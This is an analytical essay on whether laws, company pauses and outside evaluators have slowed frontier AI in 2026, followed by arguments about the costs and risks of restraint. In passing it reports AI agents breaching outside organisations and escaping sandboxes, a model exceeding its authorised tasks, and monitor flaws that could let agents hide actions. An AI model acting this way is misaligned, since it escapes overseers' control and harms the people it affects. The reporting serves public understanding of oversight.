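| Procedures | How companies test, report and open themselves to inspection | The same models may come out on the same dates |
| Releases | Which models the public can use, and when | The company may still use the model to build the next one |
| Training | Whether and when a company trains a model | A rival may train one instead |
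| Overall pace | How quickly the best systems improve | The cause may be something else, such as a shortage of chips |

Reaching a harder rung is stronger evidence of a change of course, but it isn't always better for safety. A thorough inspection might prevent more harm than a two-week pause.

People can also think one kind of change is possible and doubt another. When Elon Musk backed a call for a slower pace of AI development in September, he added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

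### From a letter to an outline for Congress

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that his view had hardened because AI systems were starting to help build their successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warned that within six to twelve months, more powerful agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his hope that slowing down might give alignment research "even an extra year or two".

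The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him, but the two governments that matter most did not. President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

Amodei's sequel of 30 November went further, by proposing what a federal law should contain. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, lists five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

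- They must assess a model's risks before they start training it and before they use it internally, as well as before release, and must publish serious incidents.
- A government agency or a licensed third party tests and audits the models, and officials can block training, internal use or release.
- Independent evaluators work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees.
- A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and officials can extend the wait.
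- Officials can stop the training or use of a model whose safeguards do not match its abilities.

Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they have obeyed the rules. A few hours after his essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

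Amodei still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. The worry about authoritarian states applies if the United States pauses alone, but not if China also pauses and each country can verify that the other has. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included everyone. Mowshowitz also writes, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic can build such systems safely, or how it would notice if it could not.

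Supporters of a ban thought the proposal too weak. Greg Casar, who sponsors the bill to outlaw superintelligence, answered that "Laws are better" than blog posts. People who oppose any restrictions thought it too strong. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports the reply of Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up. He argued that Amodei had said nothing about who would control the officials with the power to shut AI down, and that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition. His point about officials is fair, given how little the US government explained when it suspended Anthropic's models in June. His point about competition is weaker for most start-ups, because the rules would cover only companies near the frontier, but it does apply to a company trying to reach the frontier.

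### What a waiting period would do

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A simple model shows how it could work. Suppose the speed of research is proportional to the ability of the best model that researchers may use. If A(t) is the ability of the newest model at time t, and L is the length of the wait, then

A′(t) = k × A(t − L).

Ability then grows exponentially at a rate r, where r = k × e^(−rL). The table shows how long it takes to double.

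| Doubling time with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.3 months | 5.7 months |
| 1 month | 1.3 months | 2.4 months |

The wait slows a fast loop more than a slow one, as a control rod is meant to do. But the table supports an objection by Andrew Yoon, of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, who said the proposal would not stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". If automation would otherwise cut the doubling time from four months to one, a company that observed a 90-day wait would still see its doubling time fall from 5.7 months to 2.4. The wait would probably have less effect in reality than in the model, because it would not affect human researchers or additional chips, which also drive progress.

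The sharpest criticism, about Anthropic's conduct, came from Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research organisation LawAI. He agreed with much of the essay but pointed out that the company had so far supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams (2026), that draft would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a model only if the model threatened imminent catastrophe. Amodei now says getting his principles into law will be one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests that somebody write such a bill and see whether Anthropic supports it.

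### Three state laws and an accord

State laws have changed what companies must do. California's SB 53, the milder successor to the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety plan, protect employees who report dangers, and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

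New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026), though developers had to register from November. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI.

These laws create duties that a company can't drop when it changes its mind. It is less clear how much they have changed what happens inside the companies. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one document to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy for managing risk. He worries that a company could write one report for the law and another "for real".

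The federal government has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety. WPXI reports that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

### Inspectors inside the companies

Outside evaluators had begun working inside AI companies before either the accord or Amodei's first essay. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, which has since given six METR researchers lasting employee-level access. The table draws on CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* for the OpenAI pilot and UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level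 access* for the lasting arrangement.

| | OpenAI pilot | Anthropic review | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | Internal data, results from unreleased models and staff interviews | Company laptops, office space and tools like those of Anthropic's own risk staff |
| What the company can remove from publications | Sensitive information | Any information that is not public | Only narrow categories, such as customer data and details of a model's design |
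| Can evaluators reveal that it removed something? | No | Yes | Yes, and they can say whether they agree |

The pilot at OpenAI revealed several weaknesses in the system that monitors its agents, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, a broad summary of which was published.

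Anthropic published a report in August on the risks of its models, including the risk that AI would speed up AI research. METR concluded that the public version understated how much progress was already accelerating, a point that outsiders could not have checked. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

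The public has to take much of this on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes his concern about "handing out a road map for others to go faster". An inspection meant to slow a race could indeed speed it up by spreading the leader's methods. But a company can also use this reason to withhold evidence of how fast it is going.

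It is also difficult to ensure that evaluators are independent. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group, but a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports.

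On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman had promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. The accord may therefore have helped produce real inspections but also given OpenAI a weaker standard to meet.

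### What the companies stopped

Between August and November, OpenAI and Anthropic took five steps that affected releases or training.

| Step | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to deploy | The Hugging Face breach | Two weeks in August; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
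| Anthropic paused its riskier training environments and outside tests of hacking ability | Apparently, its models' breaches of three organisations during tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI stopped training its most capable models | A research model gained limited access to the internet | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests | Open-ended |
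| Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model | It wanted better security and alignment first | From November to January at the earliest |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describe the August pauses. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) covers the cancelled release.

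OpenAI used its 11-day pause in September to improve its security. It set teams of agents to break out of its closed research environments, and they succeeded by finding flaws that nobody had known about. The company repaired these and tightened its restrictions on internet access before it resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in a data compression tool that many other organisations use, so the pause may have made some of them safer too. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's claim that it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors noticing.

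Anthropic's delay is the most interesting case, because Amodei says that no safety incident caused it. The company has put off pretraining by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities. Dozens of technical staff have moved from building new abilities to safety and security work, and Anthropic is moving more than 100 others. It now trains its most sensitive models on isolated groups of computers to make the models' weights harder to steal. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

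It is also trying out a 14-day version of Amodei's waiting period. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may use the model for safety research but not to make future models more capable.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But it is only about 6% to 12% of the extra year or two he hoped for in September. Smaller experiments continue during the delay, so companies may later make up some of the lost time.

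Other models kept coming out, so a user who could not get GPT-6.1 Astra had plenty of alternatives. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, shortly before it announced the delay. The company has since put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it is better at detecting misuse. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

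### Can the pace show a difference yet?

The best public measure of the overall pace of AI progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. It shows no sign of a slowdown. Epoch AI, the research group that produces the index, reports that the best score rose by 14 to 15 points a year after 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

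The index could hardly show any effect of the companies' pauses yet. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, after its two-week pause in August but before its 11-day halt to training and Anthropic's delay. Anthropic's delay moved the start of a model's training from November to January, and models normally reach the public months after training starts, so its effect could not appear in the index before 2027.

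Pauses this short are also hard to detect in the index. At 15 points a year, the best score rises about 0.6 points in two weeks and 1.7 in six weeks. Two editions of Epoch's tables differ by 0.4 points on the score of OpenAI's o1. The best score also moves in jumps, when a company releases a new model, and the time between jumps varies for many reasons.

Competition also hides some of the effect. Suppose one company would reach a score of 180 on 1 June and its rival on 1 July. If the leader is delayed by six weeks, the rival gets there first, and the frontier reaches 180 only a month late. If the rival was due on 8 June, the frontier reaches 180 a week late.

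Even an industry-wide slowdown would take time to recognise. If every company cut its pace by a fifth, from 15 points a year to 12, the best score would be only 1.5 points below the old trend after six months and 3 points below after a year. Researchers would also have to estimate how fast progress would have been otherwise. If it would have sped up to 20 points a year but caution held it to 16, the index would show almost no change from the old pace of 15.

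METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests that such an acceleration is under way. METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers this figure very uncertain.

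The review ran from 12 August to 29 October, overlapping with the months when Anthropic was pausing its riskier training environments and Amodei was calling for a slower pace. Whatever those steps achieved, the company still went faster than it had a year before.

The estimate should be treated with caution. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may be the ones that AI is learning fastest. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. But other evidence from METR is consistent with the estimate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models are quickly getting better at the skills that AI research needs, and that this progress is getting harder to measure.

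Anthropic's figures differ so much from the public trend partly because they include models that nobody outside the company can use. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at public models could believe the rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from one jump, but that the unreleased models make that view hard to defend. If companies kept training their best models but stopped releasing them, Epoch's public index would flatten while the frontier kept advancing. Testing whether political action has slowed AI will therefore require inside access at every leading company, like the access METR has at Anthropic.

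### Political agency or corporate choice?

Actions so far have affected AI training only for weeks at a time, and only through companies acting separately. There is no evidence yet that the overall pace of AI development has slowed.

Political agency is clearest in procedures, where state legislatures have imposed duties that some companies would not have accepted voluntarily. It also accounts for one change in releases, the 18-day suspension that a government order forced on Anthropic in June. The European Commission has similar powers. But no law or order required any of the five steps that OpenAI and Anthropic took from August onwards.

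Incidents prompted most of those steps. A company whose agents have escaped has its own reasons to stop and fix its containment, such as protecting its reputation, keeping its customers and avoiding lawsuits. OpenAI would probably have paused in September even without political scrutiny, although it might have resumed sooner or told the public less.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain that way. Amodei announced it less than four weeks after the Democrats won Congress, which they take over in January, and 11 days after his company raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market flotation in history. The company might want to show that it deserves trust before Congress writes the rules. It might also believe what its chief executive has been saying. Actualno reports that Anthropic's shares rose by 5% on the day of the essay, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to hurt the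 company much, though share prices move for many reasons.

Employee pressure falls somewhere between politics and corporate choice. The employees who signed the July letter acted together to change their companies' course, which is political agency even though no government took part. Amodei describes a quieter form of the same influence. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

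Politicians are starting to take up the companies' proposals. According to Lau and colleagues, Lori Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act would require companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to build new models. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus. Outside Congress, a group called Irreplaceable has launched a campaign, costing at least $1 million, to halt all frontier development. It is modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. The bill, the caucus and the campaign have not yet gone beyond words.

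A company can reverse measures it adopts voluntarily. OpenAI decided for itself when its training was safe enough to resume, and Anthropic will decide in January whether its safeguards are good enough. Amodei accepts that only a law can make every company comply. He also wrote in September that some of the agreements between companies that would do most to slow the pace are legally difficult without government support, so even companies that all wanted to slow down might need a government's help.

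## Is it worth trying when success is unlikely and could backfire?

Many campaigns to control a technology fail, and a few that succeed do harm. Someone could agree that laws and treaties can change the course of AI and still think a particular attempt isn't worth making.

The economist Albert Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, found that opponents of reform had relied on three arguments since the French Revolution. The futility argument is that a reform will change nothing important. The perversity argument is that it will produce the opposite of what the reformers want. The jeopardy argument is that it will endanger something valuable, often an earlier reform. Hirschman associated these arguments with conservatives, but noted that any group out of power tends to use them. He added that the first two are hard to combine, because a reform can't both change nothing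 and make matters worse.

An old argument can still be right. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, thinks the best response is to test all three arguments against evidence. Researchers can do this for cigarette warnings, which many governments have tried. No government has tried a worldwide limit on AI, so for AI we mostly have to work out what would make each argument true.

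### When a small effect counts as nothing

Grace suspects that people who worry about AI treat any force above zero as unlimited. By that reasoning, a temporary delay is worthless, and so is a rule that misses one dangerous project. She admits that her suspicion may be unfair, but Smith came close to this reasoning when he called a gain of two to five years "small potatoes".

Suppose the world faces a 2% risk of catastrophe every year. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten years is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. If a policy halves the yearly risk, that chance rises to 90%. The policy removes nearly half of the risk for that decade, though a serious danger remains.

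| Yearly risk | Chance of escaping for 10 years | Chance of escaping for 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% throughout | 82% | 36% |
| 1% for ten years, then 2% | 90% | 40% |
| 1% throughout | 90% | 61% |

At a risk of 1% a year, the catastrophe takes 100 years to arrive on average, rather than 50 at 2%. A fatalist can correctly reply that the chance of escape still falls towards zero over enough centuries at either rate, but the delay is real. Even a policy that lapses after ten years does some lasting good, as the middle row shows.

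Sunstein similarly warns against judging a policy by the size of the problem. Smoking kills about 480,000 Americans a year, so a measure that prevented 1,000 of those deaths would hardly show in the statistics. At his figure of $10 million per life, the measure would still be worth about $10 billion a year.

Grace points out that even a one-year delay gives eight billion people another year, and only a tiny part of that time has to go into making AI safer. Public opinion and relations between countries also change, as opinion did in February 2020 when Covid was spreading, so a short delay could lead to a longer one. If each year brings a 10% chance that events make a lasting agreement possible, the chance that one becomes possible is 19% over two extra years and 41% over five.

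Events can also make success less likely, for example if a war destroys an agreement that was within reach. Grace's argument is strongest for someone who expects disaster by default, since events can hardly make that outlook worse. Someone who thinks the present course is fairly safe has more to lose from waiting.

The futility argument is sound when an action doesn't change the probability of the outcome. This often happens because someone else offsets the action, as when a town refuses a data centre and the developer builds it in the next county.

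### One person among millions

Even if a campaign could succeed, one person's part in it may seem to make no difference. A petition with 40,000 names would probably have had the same effect with 39,999, and this is true of each signer. But if they had all declined to sign for that reason, there would have been no petition.

Philosophers often answer with examples of thresholds, where one more person's action can trigger a large effect. Suppose a town must hold a vote on a flood barrier if 1,000 residents ask for one, and the vote is worth £5 million to the town. A resident expects between 500 and 1,499 other people to sign and thinks every number in that range is equally likely. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that exactly 999 others sign, so that her signature triggers the vote. Signing takes her about a minute and is worth £5,000 to the town on average.

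This depends on her not knowing where the total will fall. If the organisers already have 3,000 names, or can expect only 50, her signature is worth almost nothing. Most of the £5,000 benefit would also go to other people. On the potholed lane, a household that paid £100 got back only £15, but its neighbours got £285 between them. The calculation therefore gives people who care about their neighbours a reason to act, but it doesn't solve the collective action problem for those who don't.

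The same reasoning applies to elections. Andrew Gelman and two colleagues estimated that the average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If the better candidate would have been worth an extra $100 to each of 300 million Americans, a vote for that candidate was worth $500 on average.

### A 1% chance and eight billion lives

When the stakes are as large as human extinction, this kind of calculation can make an unlikely campaign look extremely valuable. Suppose a campaign has a 1% chance of getting a policy passed, and the policy would cut the chance of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people by one percentage point. The expected benefit is

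0.01 × 0.01 × 8 billion = 800,000 lives.

If there is a 40% chance that the policy would backfire and raise the risk by one percentage point instead, the expected benefit falls to (0.6 − 0.4) × 800,000, or 160,000 lives. If the chance of backfiring is 50%, the expected benefit is zero, and if it is 60%, the expected result is a loss of 160,000 lives. If the possible harm is twice as large as the possible benefit, the campaign is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below one in three.

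One objection is that nobody has measured any of these numbers. Suppose the campaign costs $100 million. Saving an expected 160,000 lives would then cost $625 per life, much less than the several thousand dollars the best health charities need. But if the chance of success is 0.01% rather than 1%, the campaign saves an expected 1,600 lives at $62,500 each, and the money would do more good elsewhere. Few people could say with confidence which chance is closer to the truth.

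Another objection is that huge stakes can seem to justify almost anything. Nick Bostrom wrote in 2013 that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, because so many people could live in the future. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, recalls writing that he felt "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians taking this literally. Anyone who took it literally might have to hand over their wallet to any stranger who promised to save trillions of lives, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

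A small probability can still be well founded. The voter's 1 in 60 million is one person's share of an effect that certainly exists, since elections decide who governs, while the stranger offers no evidence of any effect. A campaign for an AI law lies between the two, because legislatures sometimes pass laws that people campaign for, but nobody knows how much a given law would reduce the risk of extinction. The total of 160,000 lives therefore deserves little trust. The calculation still shows that the decision depends heavily on whether the policy is more likely to help or to harm, which people can investigate without agreeing on the chance of extinction.

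### How restraint could make things worse

Hirschman accepted that policies can backfire but thought this was much rarer than critics claim. Compulsory seat belts may make some drivers less careful, but they are unlikely to cause more deaths than they prevent. More often, a side effect cancels only part of the benefit. He had investigated a 1936 land reform in Colombia. According to most local accounts, it had driven tenants off the land it was supposed to give them, but he concluded from the historical record that the law had done considerable good.

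Acting on a claim that a policy will backfire can itself do harm. Critics of poor relief in England argued that it created poverty by rewarding idleness. In 1834 Parliament responded by restricting relief to workhouses and making them grim enough to deter applicants. The results were so cruel that they discredited the argument for a long time.

Hirschman's main reason for optimism was that governments make policy repeatedly and in small steps, so they can notice a perverse effect and correct it. This is true of seat belt policy but may not be true of superintelligence, where a single mistake could be impossible to correct. The ways a slowdown might backfire therefore need more attention than his general view suggests.

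Grace raises a worry, taken from the writer Scott Alexander, that pressure to slow down works mainly on careful companies. Suppose a careful company and a reckless one are equally likely to build the first superintelligence, and the chance of disaster is 10% if the careful one does and 30% if the reckless one does. The overall risk is then 20%. If protesters persuade only the careful company to stop, the risk rises to 30%. A law that cut both companies' risks by a third would lower the overall risk to about 13%.

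The pauses of 2026 partly fit the worrying case, since OpenAI and Anthropic held back some work while competitors kept releasing models. But a laboratory that leaves the race can still do safety research. Grace built a rough model in which half of one side's safety work also protects its rival, and the rival spends everything on speed. With her numbers, the careful side does best by giving up any chance of winning and working only on safety, though she stresses that small changes to the numbers can reverse the result. In the example of the two laboratories, the careful one should drop out if its research would bring its rival's risk below 20%, which requires the rival to use that research.

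Safety research can also backfire. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* argues that selfish developers would accept bigger gambles than humanity should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. A developer who would have waited at a 40% risk of disaster might go ahead if those techniques cut the risk to 20%.

A ban on large training runs might also lead to a sudden jump in model size when it ended. Suppose the compute available for a single run doubles every year, and governments freeze the size of runs for three years. When the freeze ends, a developer can train a model with eight times as much compute as any earlier one. Without the freeze, people would first have seen models with two and four times as much, and could have learned from their failures. The freeze would have removed those warnings without delaying the largest and most dangerous model.

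This example assumes that chip makers keep investing as if there were no freeze. If companies can't train larger models, they have less reason to buy chips, although they would still need many to run existing models. Governments could also limit the supply of chips, or lift the freeze in steps. Better algorithms are harder to restrict, so a freeze that stops training but allows research is more vulnerable to this problem. Grace considers the argument plausible but knows of no analysis that settles it.

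When to slow down matters too. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, concludes that under many assumptions it would be best to move quickly until AGI is possible and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He warns that people who see an early pause as pointless may refuse a later one that matters more. But people may not recognise the right moment, and unprepared governments can't pause at short notice. These are reasons to start slowing down earlier, as Christiano proposes.

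Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. An exemption for national security might push research into military projects with less public oversight. Countries might accuse each other of cheating. Clumsy rules might slow useful products while doing nothing about the danger. Grace is less worried about clumsy rules, because she expects badly aimed obstruction to slow most things in the area, including the dangerous work. That justifies clumsy rules only if the useful products matter much less than the danger. Bostrom gives no probabilities for the problems he lists, and someone could list just as many ways that continuing at full speed could go wrong.

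Some of the best evidence that restraint can do harm comes from nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records from power plants to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. In the United States, safety rules raised the cost of new reactors, and utilities kept burning coal. Rising interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand had also led utilities to begin canceling reactors in the 1970s.

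Germany did reduce its risk of a nuclear accident, so the policy was perverse only if its aim was to protect people's health in general. As Sunstein notes, perversity and jeopardy tend to merge when the goal is broad. Either way, the harm came from what people used instead of nuclear power. Before limiting frontier AI, we should also check what people would use instead. A limit would do little harm if hospitals switched to specialised medical systems that worked just as well, but patients could suffer if the only substitute was an older and less accurate model.

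### Lost cures and protected companies

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. In his simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left to live without it and 1,400 years with it. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it now increases life expectancy when

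(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, x would have to be below 33%.

This calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, but many people who want restraint are asking for a delay. If superintelligence would end all deaths from the day it arrived, about 62 million people, or 0.8% of the world's population, would die during each year of delay. Counting only people alive today, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If the risk starts at 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, it makes sense to wait nine or ten years.

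In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk is very high and safety research is slow. The case for an early launch is stronger when safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low enough, or very slow, because people gain little by waiting.

Bostrom leaves out future generations, who would never exist if everyone died, and says that his results do not by themselves imply a policy. Haggstrom thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this part of the analysis first. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. The comparison with surgery is weakest on this point, because a patient who agrees to a dangerous operation risks only their own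 life.

In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) argues that restraint would mean giving up much less than this. He proposes a hard limit on the compute that developers may use to train and run a model, and thinks that AI below the limit could provide nearly all the benefits people want. He adds that if some benefits require superhuman systems, people can build those systems later, once they are safe, but probably can't undo a decision to build them now. His first claim is uncertain, since nobody knows what it would take to cure ageing. His argument for waiting is more convincing, although a delay wouldn't help people who are dying now.

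Some people fear that a pause would never end. Grace finds this hard to take seriously, because she expects delays to be finite by default. But a finite delay can still last for decades, as the American ban on strep A vaccine trials did.

Restrictions can also protect companies that are already ahead. When the EU's data protection law took effect in May 2018, websites dropped some of the outside firms that supplied their tools for advertising and measuring traffic. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites were more likely to drop small firms, which made the market 17% more concentrated within a week. Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of the year, but it persisted among advertising firms. Rules that cover only frontier models would spare most small AI developers. A licensing system that let only two or three companies build the most powerful models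 would be harder to justify, because it could give them lasting power over everyone else.

### The vulnerable world

The most serious risk of restraint is to freedom. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asked readers to imagine that physicists had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear explosion at home with glass, metal and electricity. Among billions of people, a few would have used it.

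Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and getting states to cooperate. To illustrate such policing, he describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officials step in when software detects something suspicious. He does not recommend building this system now. A government that had it could crush all opposition, perhaps permanently, which might itself be a catastrophe.

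Restraining AI would require much less surveillance than this as long as training a frontier model takes so many chips that inspectors can monitor data centres rather than people's homes. If that changed, or a dangerous model spread to ordinary computers, governments would be under pressure to search far more widely. People who fear surveillance therefore have a reason to support narrow limits early, provided the law stops officials from using the inspections for anything else.

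### When it is better to do nothing

A low chance of success isn't enough to justify inaction. A cheap campaign with a 1% chance of passing a good law may be worth running, while an expensive one with a 60% chance of passing a harmful law is not.

Doing nothing is better when a proposal's expected harm exceeds its expected benefit and nobody can improve the proposal. For example, if a careful laboratory would hand the lead to a reckless rival by stopping, and the rival would ignore the laboratory's safety research, the laboratory should probably keep going. But if the two could stop together under inspection, it should try to negotiate that.

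It can also be better to wait when good information will arrive before anything irreversible can happen. If a government will know in three months whether a model can help make a deadly virus, and the developer has secured the model and won't release it before then, an immediate ban on all similar research would achieve little. But three months is too long to wait if the model's weights are already on the internet.

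Sometimes the same people could do more good with a different plan. The campaign with a 40% chance of backfiring had an expected benefit of 160,000 lives. If another year of work on the policy's design could lower that chance to 10%, the expected benefit would rise to 640,000 lives, and the organisers should wait unless the delay would ruin the campaign's chance of success.

Inaction is also the better choice when the remedy would be harder to undo than the harm it is meant to prevent. Permanent surveillance of everyone would be a bad way to prevent AI accidents that a society could survive and learn from. If the danger is extinction, the choice is much closer, and it depends on whether less intrusive measures, such as inspecting data centres, could remove most of the risk.
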